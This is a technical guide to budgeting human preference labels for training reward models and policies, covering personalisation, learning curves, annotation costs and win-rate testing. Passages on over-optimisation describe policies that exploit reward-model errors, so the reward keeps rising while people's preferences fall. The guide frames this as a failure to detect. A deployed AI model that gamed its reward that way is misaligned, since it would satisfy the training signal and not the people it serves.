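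The researchers started with 18,319 choices from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare two chatbots' answers. They used GPT-4o to guess the reasons for each choice and to group the resulting 4,469 distinct reasons into 230 categories. They kept the 21 categories that appeared in at least 1% of the data. These contain more than 89% of the 4,469 reasons.

The figure measures how many of GPT-4o's explanations fit into common categories. The analysis never compared one person's choices with another's, so it doesn't show how much of the difference between people these categories explain. The largest category, clarity, appeared in 48% of the data. If nearly everyone values clarity, it explains many choices but little of the difference between people.

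The researchers also asked 50 people to explain other users' choices by selecting from five suggested reasons and "other reason(s)", which they selected 8.35% of the time. This supports using the list as a vocabulary for explaining choices, but again provides little evidence about how individuals differ.

Shenfeld and colleagues tested the number of features more directly. With 40 answers per person, accuracy improved little beyond six features. But language models supplied many of the answers, so real people may vary in more ways.

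### The labels behind the first few answers

A new user's ten answers are useful only because other people, or simulated people, have already given thousands.

| Method | Answers per new person | People behind the shared part | Their answers | New people tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PReF | 15 | Up to 84, simulated | Up to 8,400 | 28 volunteers |
| Reward features | 10 to 30 | 60, simulated | About 190,000 | 500, simulated |
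| LoRe, chatbot answers | 9 | 1,000, simulated | 45,000 | 1,000, simulated |
| LoRe, summaries | 50 | 20 annotators | 2,000 or 3,000 | 20 annotators |
| LoRe, PRISM | About 4 | 643 users | About 2,500 | 643 users |
| FSPO | 4 or 8 in a simulated test | 1,500, simulated | Over a million across all tasks | 50 people |

PRISM is a collection of feedback on chatbots from 1,500 people in 75 countries. LoRe's seemingly small label totals for real people exclude the labels used to train an existing reward model, which supplied the 4,096 numbers that describe each output.

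Barreto and colleagues fitted personal weights to the internal features of an ordinary reward model, trained without distinguishing between raters. With ten answers per user, accuracy was 62.9%, almost the same as without personalization. The reward model's training labels therefore have to record who gave each answer.

They should also come from many people. Barreto and colleagues proved a bound on how far a model's average loss on the training labels can be from its loss in the whole population. For m people with n answers each, the main term is proportional to

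$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{m}\left(\frac{V_{\text{within}}}{n} + V_{\text{between}}\right)}$$

Here $V_{\text{within}}$ is how much the loss varies among one person's answers, and $V_{\text{between}}$ is how much the average loss varies among people. Suppose these are 0.2 and 0.02. If 20 people give 300 answers each, the expression is 0.032, and unlimited answers from the same people would barely lower it. If 600 people give ten answers each, which is also 6,000 labels, the expression is 0.008.

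The bound is lowest with one answer per person, but I wouldn't collect labels that way. The features come from patterns across a person's answers, such as liking both warmth and detail, and a single answer can't show these patterns.

### Results with real people

In the PReF study, each of the 28 volunteers compared 30 pairs. The first 15 answers set the weights. Each of the other 15 pairs contained GPT-4o's default answer and a version adapted to the volunteer. The volunteers preferred the adapted version 67% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 57 to 77%. The features came entirely from simulated users, so at least some of what the simulation captured carried over to people.

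The 50 participants in the FSPO study preferred FSPO's answers to the base model's 68% of the time, and to those of a model fine-tuned to imitate varied answers 72% of the time.

Neither study shows how much of the gain came from personalization, because some of the changes may have pleased everyone. In FSPO's simulated tests, a model trained with the same loss but apparently without the personal examples beat the base model in 72.4% of comparisons, compared with 82.6% for FSPO. A better control would show each participant some answers adapted to a different participant.

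Other tests use recorded answers from real people and measure how often a model predicts the choices of people who were not in its training data.

| Data and source of the test | One model for everyone | LoRe | Newer method |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, LoRe paper | 61.0% | 71.0% | – |
| PRISM, VRF paper | 60.2% | 59.7% | 61.6% (VRF) |
| Summaries, LoRe paper | 64.3% | 66.7% | – |
| Summaries, VRF paper | 60.4% | 61.0% | 62.4% (VRF) |
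| Summaries, PerSPL paper | 65.2% | 67.7% | 70.3% (PerSPL) |
| Chatbot Arena, PerSPL paper | 78.1% | 78.4% | 81.0% (PerSPL) |

*Accuracy for new people. The summary tests use 150 answers from each training annotator.*

LoRe's ten-point gain on PRISM disappeared in the later test by Lee and colleagues. Although they fine-tuned a model with 0.6 billion parameters, while Bose and colleagues built on a larger, fixed one, a gain of ten points from four answers now looks doubtful. On summaries, personalization helped by roughly one to five points in all three papers. On Chatbot Arena, with 12 answers per new person, PerSPL gained about three points, roughly the size of the variation between runs.

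Results look better with simulated users. With nine answers from each user, LoRe reached 93.3% on the most varied group, compared with 86.4% for one shared model. But those users' utilities were weighted sums of ten reward models' scores, which is the form LoRe assumes.

If someone has already written a lot, a model may be able to learn their preferences from that writing instead of from comparisons. On review text, *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) reports that a profile built from a user's past content, without preference labels, performed as well as VPL, an earlier method that learns from the user's comparisons. Another such method, GPO, did slightly better.

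### A taste that the features miss

Suppose a new user cares only about whether an apology includes an offer to finish earlier next time, and neither warmth nor brevity is related to that. We could still fit weights to this user's three answers, and the table of probabilities would look just as convincing, but the weights would predict only about half of the user's other choices correctly. More answers wouldn't improve the predictions, because the fitted weights would just shrink towards zero.

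Limits on the weights can prevent a model from representing some tastes, even when its features cover the right subject. LoRe, VRF and PerSPL use weights that are never negative and sum to 1, so a person's reward is a weighted average of the shared rewards. If every shared reward favours A over B, the model can't represent someone who prefers B. In the example, it can't represent the user with a weight of −1 for warmth unless another feature rewards coolness. PReF and reward-feature models allow negative weights.

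To detect the problem, we can leave some of the person's answers out of the fit and try to predict them. If we hold out 20 answers and accept weights that predict at least 14, weights no better than chance would pass 6% of the time, and weights with 80% accuracy would fail 9% of the time. With ten held-out answers and a pass mark of eight, the chance-level weights would pass 5% of the time, but the 80% accurate weights would fail 32% of the time. A reliable check can therefore take more answers than the fit. Holding out one answer at a time and refitting uses every answer for both fitting and checking, and each refit takes only about a tenth of a second.

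The shared model should also be tested on the held-out answers, because a personalized model can beat chance and still predict worse than the shared one. In Lee and colleagues' tests on highly varied simulated users, PReF predicted 94% of new choices by users in its training data but only 81% of choices by new users. A single model for everyone predicted 90.5% of the new users' choices, so personalization made predictions for them worse. Twenty answers can reveal a failure as large as the one in the apology example, but detecting a gain or loss of a few percentage points requires data from many people.

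If the weights fail the check, the shared model is the safer choice for that person. If the person can say what is missing, the team can add a feature for it by hand, which Barreto and colleagues list as one advantage of a weighted sum. In this example, we could add a feature for whether the apology offers to finish earlier, then refit the weights to the answers we already have.

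## Deciding how many labels to buy

A team usually has to decide how many labels to buy before it knows how much another thousand would help. The best guide is a learning curve, which plots quality against the number of labels. Reward models and policies have different curves, so the right number depends on which one the team is training with the labels.

### Reward models gain about a point per doubling

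The classic curve comes from *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, whose researchers trained reward models on 8,000 to 64,000 human comparisons. Each doubling of the labels raised accuracy on held-out labels by about 1.1 percentage points, and each doubling of the model's size raised it by about 1.8. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) gives a rough formula for labels on helpfulness:

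$$\text{accuracy} \approx 0.72 + 0.007\,\ln\frac{P}{10^{11}} + 0.015\,\ln\frac{D}{80{,}000}$$

P is the number of parameters and D is the number of labels. If the logarithms are natural, as written here, doubling D adds 1.0 point. A model with 10 billion parameters would reach 67% with 10,000 labels and 70% with 80,000. The formula did not hold for the summarisation data, where the curves were much less regular.

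The first labels can improve a reward model very little. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large reward model in place of annotators and trained smaller ones on its labels. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the smaller models were barely better than chance, whatever their size. Using four times as many labels helped a lot, but training on the same labels four times did not help. These reward models started from plain language models. A team can now start from a model already trained on public preference data, which may avoid the slow start.

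*WorldPM* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, suggests how much such a start helps. The team trained preference models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, then fine-tuned them on sets of 7,000 to 800,000 human labels. Starting from WorldPM improved many test results by more than 5%. If that means percentage points of accuracy, matching that gain at the older slope would take about 32 times as many labels. More data also kept improving the models' ability to spot deceptive answers, but performance on subjective preferences showed no such trend.

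*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that adding 12 million uncurated pairs to a small seed set hardly improved the reward model. With curation, 290,000 pairs were enough to train an 8-billion-parameter model that beat the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters. Fewer than 20 annotators did the human part of that work over about nine months, producing 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week.

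Accuracy also has a ceiling, because the held-out labels are themselves noisy. If two annotators agree on a share A of pairs, even a perfect predictor can match at most

$$\frac{1+\sqrt{2A-1}}{2}$$

of the labels. At the 72.6% agreement among InstructGPT's annotators, that is 84%. A reward model at 75% may therefore be closer to the limit than it looks.

### Policies follow an even flatter curve

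The most detailed recent curve of policy reward against number of comparisons is in Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model. They then used each small model to select among a fixed policy's outputs and recorded the highest true reward this selection could achieve.

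For the smallest model, the gain rose almost linearly with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. A line in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 99.0% for a line in log M and 57.1% for a line in M. The first two fit almost equally well, and log M fit slightly better when the labels were noisy. In either case, each tenfold increase in labels gives about the same improvement as the last one, or a little less.

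The theory behind the curve is simple. M comparisons involve at most 2M outputs, so the labels can at best identify the best of those 2M. If utilities follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the best of n outputs is on average no more than σ√(2 ln n) above the mean. Aouad and colleagues combine this with the limit set by the KL divergence K between the trained policy and the original:

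$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

Here p is the share of the labelled outputs that are relevant to a new prompt. With p = 0.01 and no limit on K, 1,000 labels can achieve at most 2.5σ, 10,000 labels at most 3.3σ, and 100,000 labels at most 3.9σ.

The experiment has two important gaps, since the researchers selected or reweighted outputs without training a policy, and no people supplied labels. They also used 300 comparisons for every prompt, so the 600-label model had data from only two prompts. A team with 600 labels would normally spread them over several hundred prompts and might do considerably better.

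### Why the two curves flatten at different points

The minimum in the formula explains much of the difference. Once ln(1 + 2pM) exceeds K, more labels cannot raise the limit unless the policy also moves further from its starting point. With p = 0.01, this happens at about 950 labels for K = 3 (slightly less than the divergence from picking the best of 64) and at about 20,000 for K = 6. A lightly trained policy can therefore stop improving while its reward model is still getting more accurate.

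A policy can improve a lot by learning a few general lessons, such as "be specific", whereas a reward model has to order pairs that differ in many ways. This fits Melikidze and colleagues' finding that 5,000 to 10,000 selected pairs were enough for the policy, but reward models needed about 40,000.

*On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work showing that the spread of a reward model's scores can matter more for training than its accuracy. If all of the policy's outputs get nearly the same score, the policy learns very slowly, even if the reward model ranks them correctly. A team that wants a better policy should therefore measure the policy's performance and not rely on reward-model accuracy alone.

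### Optimising hard against too few labels

More training can make a policy worse when the reward model has seen few labels. Gao and colleagues measured this for best-of-n selection, where the reward model picks the best of n outputs. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the true reward followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

The first term is the real improvement, and the second is the damage from exploiting the reward model's errors. The reward peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls back to zero at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times as large.

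Suppose α = 1 and β = 0.2. The best stopping point is then d = 2.5, or a KL of 6.25, where the gain is 1.25. If a smaller set of labels raises β to 0.4, the best stopping point moves to a KL of 1.56 and the gain falls to 0.63. A team that still trains to a KL of 6.25 gains nothing. These values are invented, since Gao and colleagues found no clean rule linking α and β to the number of labels, though they did find that more labels gave higher true rewards and less over-optimisation.

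People's judgements show the same pattern. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, annotators compared summaries from policies that had been trained to different degrees using the same reward model. Light training improved the summaries, but further training made them worse, and eventually the reward model's scores became negatively correlated with the annotators' preferences. DPO has the same problem, even though it skips the reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that win rates under DPO-style losses also rise and then fall, following the curve that Gao and colleagues had fitted to reinforcement learning.

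Saving several versions of the policy during training and comparing them is useful because the last one is often not the best, especially with few labels.

### Demonstrations or preference labels

A team can also pay people to write answers for the model to imitate. In *Balancing the Budget*, Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025) studied how to divide a budget between these demonstrations and preference labels. Their more than 1,000 training runs covered summarisation, helpfulness, instruction following and school mathematics, with budgets of 100 to 20,000 examples, and mainly used Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. Each run used supervised fine-tuning on the demonstrations, then DPO on the preference labels.

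Below 1,000 examples, using only demonstrations worked best. With larger budgets, the best mix had a larger share of preference labels, often about three-quarters. On three of the four tasks, 5,000 examples with 25% demonstrations did as well as 20,000 with 75% demonstrations.

Using no demonstrations worked badly, especially in mathematics. The untrained model often gave an answer without showing its working, and it did not learn the required format from DPO alone. Spending just under 10% of the budget on demonstrations improved results on mathematics by 15 to 20%.

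The study began with base models, which had learned only to predict text. Most small teams start from a model that already follows instructions, so someone else has already done the first stage of training. For these teams, the result below 1,000 examples is a weak reason to avoid preference labels. It is a better reason to write a few dozen demonstrations when the model never produces the kind of output the team wants, because annotators can choose only among the outputs they are shown.

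Price matters less than one might expect when choosing between demonstrations and preference labels. Raghavendra and colleagues cite $0.50 to $1.00 for a human demonstration and $0.67 for a human preference label. When they varied the ratio of the two prices, preference labels were still the better purchase in most cases once the model had some demonstrations. However, an expert's long written answer would cost far more than a dollar.

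The split also doesn't need to be exact. In *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs*, Wang, Verma and colleagues (2026) found that, on most tasks, 55 to 75% of the possible range of splits came within 10% of the best result. They recommend testing five splits on a small model and using the middle of the good range for the large one. This came within 5% of the large model's best result in 94.3% of cases.

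That procedure saves computation but not labels. One of the five splits is all demonstrations and another is all preference labels, so a team needs the full budget's worth of each before it can run the test. The test is therefore useful mainly when there is public data for a similar task. Wang and colleagues also left budgets below 5,000 examples out of their main analysis because results there were noisy and sometimes got worse with more data. A team with 1,000 labels can expect the same problems.

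### More prompts or more outputs per prompt

A team that can buy 1,000 comparisons can label one pair for each of 1,000 prompts or ten pairs for each of 100. Using more prompts is usually better, because ten comparisons on one prompt provide little information about the others. The exception is when each prompt takes a long time to read.

Survey statistics has a formula for this trade-off. Suppose a prompt takes $c_1$ seconds to read and each comparison another $c_2$. To estimate an average such as a win rate, the best number of comparisons per prompt is

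$$k = \sqrt{\frac{c_1}{c_2}\cdot\frac{V_{\text{within}}}{V_{\text{between}}}}$$

where $V_{\text{within}}$ is the variance among answers about the same prompt and $V_{\text{between}}$ the variance among prompts. With two minutes for an article, 40 seconds per comparison of two summaries, and four times as much variance within prompts as between them, k is about 3.5. For a one-line prompt that takes two seconds to read, it is below 1, so one comparison is enough. The formula is only a rough guide for training, which needs more than an average.

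A training pair can also be chosen from more than two outputs. *Finding the Sweet Spot* compared DPO on the better and worse of two outputs with DPO on the best and worst of five, ranked by reward score.

| Starting model | Before DPO | Best and worst of 2 | Best and worst of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, instruction-tuned | 23.8% | 31.9% | 45.2% |
| Mistral, instruction-tuned | 17.6% | 22.0% | 31.0% |
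| Llama, supervised fine-tuning only | 7.5% | 10.7% | 16.6% |
| Mistral, supervised fine-tuning only | 6.9% | 15.1% | 16.0% |

*Length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.*

Five outputs gave large gains in three of the four cases, but a person who reads five outputs instead of two covers at most 40% as many prompts in the same time. Since policy curves are so flat, losing 60% of the prompts may well reduce performance by less than the gains in the table. Nobody seems to have tested this with people, who would also make more mistakes than a reward score. Going far beyond five outputs doesn't help. When Jinnai and Honda spent a fixed labeling budget on all 128 outputs per prompt, the policy did worse than with random pairs.

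### What small subsets achieve

Another way to find out how many labels are enough is to train on part of an existing collection. Guo and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct write five outputs for each UltraFeedback prompt, and used an existing reward model to estimate the chance that each output would be preferred to each of the others. They then chose the prompts for which these chances varied most, because on those prompts some of the model's outputs are clearly better than others.

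Training on the top 10% of prompts raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 24.2% to 37.0%, while training on the whole collection raised it to 36.4%. UltraFeedback's labels came from GPT-4, although the paper describes them as human.

The difference of 0.6 points is well within chance, which suggests that about 6,000 pairs did as well as 60,000. It is less clear whether the choice of prompts explains this, because the experiment had no random 10% for comparison. In a separate test with half of the prompts, the top half beat a random half by between 0.2 and 3.4 points on the length-adjusted score. Most of the saving may be due to the flat curve, where adding pairs barely changes the score.

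*AIR* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar conclusion about size. With 14,000 pairs labelled by a model, better choices of prompts, pairs and scoring method raised the average over six benchmarks by 5.3 points. The choice of pairs contributed the most, 2.5 points, and the choice of prompts the least, 1.1. However, prompts with a low variance in scores worked best, the opposite of Guo and colleagues' advice. The results may differ because *AIR* measured the variance among outputs from different models, not just the policy's own. Until someone reconciles them, random prompts from the intended use are a reasonable choice.

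More labels sometimes still improve results at this scale. *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning* (2025) trains a model to be helpful within a limit on harm. The model became less helpful as it was trained on smaller shares of about 27,000 pairs.

### How many comparisons a test needs

Finding out whether training worked also takes labels. The usual test shows people outputs from the new policy and the old one, in random order, and counts how often they prefer the new one. If the true win rate is w, the number of comparisons needed is

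$$n = \left(\frac{1.96 \times 0.5 + 0.84\sqrt{w(1-w)}}{w-0.5}\right)^2$$

This gives an 80% chance of detecting the improvement, with a 5% risk of seeing a difference when there is none.

| True win rate | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|
| 52% | 4,900 |
| 55% | 780 |
| 60% | 194 |
| 65% | 85 |
| 70% | 47 |

Telling a 55% win rate from 50% takes more comparisons than the number of marks HERO needed to train an image generator. If annotators flip 10% of their answers by mistake, the observed win rate drops to 54% and the number of comparisons needed rises to about 1,220. Each comparison should use a different prompt, since repeated judgements on the same few prompts are not independent.

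The best way to choose between two new policies is to compare them directly. Testing each against the old policy instead would take about 1,560 comparisons per policy to tell a 55% win rate from a 50% one, for a total four times what a direct comparison needs.

### A $4,000 budget from start to finish

Suppose a team has $4,000 and pays annotators $20 an hour. If each comparison takes two minutes, it costs about $0.67, and the budget covers 6,000 comparisons, or 200 hours of work. Four people working 25 hours a week would finish in two weeks.

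| Purpose | Comparisons | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out set for measuring accuracy | 600 | 20 | $400 |
| Pilot | 1,000 | 33 | $667 |
| Up to three further batches of 1,200 | 3,600 | 120 | $2,400 |
| Final test of the policy | 800 | 27 | $533 |

The team first sets aside the held-out and final test prompts. It then trains reward models on 250, 500 and all 1,000 pilot labels, and fits a straight line to accuracy against the logarithm of the number of labels. Retraining costs little. Wang and colleagues put the computing cost of DPO on an 8-billion-parameter model at about $0.0003 per example, so even a run on 4,600 labels would cost less than $2.

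The stopping rule is to buy another batch only if the line predicts at least 1.5 points more accuracy for its $800. There is one exception. Because of the slow start that Gao and colleagues found, the team doesn't stop for a flat curve before it has 2,000 labels. With invented accuracies, the project might go like this:

| Training labels | Held-out accuracy | Predicted gain from the next 1,200 | Decision |
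|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 58% | – | – |
| 500 | 61% | – | – |
| 1,000 | 64% | 3.4 points | Buy |
| 2,200 | 66.5% | 1.7 points | Buy |
| 3,400 | 68% | 1.2 points | Stop |

The predictions are rough because, with 600 held-out labels, each accuracy has a standard error of about 2 points, so the team can't reliably tell a gain of 1.7 points from one of 1.2. The rule mainly keeps the team from buying labels out of habit. The team can get a second estimate without buying extra labels by measuring the current reward model's accuracy on each new batch before training on it. If the new batches contain outputs from an updated policy, this estimate is also the better one, because the held-out set then contains outputs the policy no longer produces.

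Finally, the team trains the policy, chooses a version by reading outputs from several stages of training, and runs the final test once. If annotators prefer the new policy in 452 of 800 comparisons, its win rate is 56.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of 53 to 60%. The team tests only once because each extra test gives a policy that never improved another chance to pass. Such a policy has a 2.5% chance of passing a single test, since the other half of the 5% error risk is that it looks worse. If the team tested after the pilot and after each of the two batches, with fresh comparisons each time, the chance of passing at least once would be about 7%.

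If the result is good but not good enough, the unspent $800 would best go toward labels on the new policy's outputs, given how much Asghari and colleagues gained from collecting labels during training.

### Signs of too few labels

The clearest warning is a reward that keeps rising while people's preference for the policy stays flat or falls. A team can catch this at little cost by having someone compare 50 pairs of outputs, each with one from an early version of the policy and one from a late version. That is too few to detect a small improvement, but usually enough to reveal that the policy has started to exploit its reward model.

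Growing length is a related sign, because length is one of the easiest patterns to learn from a small set of labels. In the summarisation study, when an improvement made a summary shorter, people preferred the improved version 76.4% of the time. The largest reward model tested scored the improved version higher only 62.6% of the time, although it had learned from tens of thousands of labels.

A policy can also lose abilities that the labels don't cover. *Finding the Sweet Spot* checked its models on standard tests of science questions, common sense, truthfulness and mathematics. Running a few such tests before and after training takes no human labels. If scores drop, the first remedy to try is training less or raising the KL penalty, before buying more labels.

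Results that change with the random seed are another bad sign. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024), a reproduction of the summarisation work, used four seeds and included the failed runs in its analysis. If three seeds give win rates of 52, 58 and 63%, a single run is weak evidence about the labels.

As a last check, the team can split the training labels into two random halves and train a reward model on each. If the two models often disagree about which of the policy's outputs is best, the choice still depends on which labels the team happened to buy. If they nearly always agree, more labels of the same kind are unlikely to change much, though both models may share a bias from the annotators.
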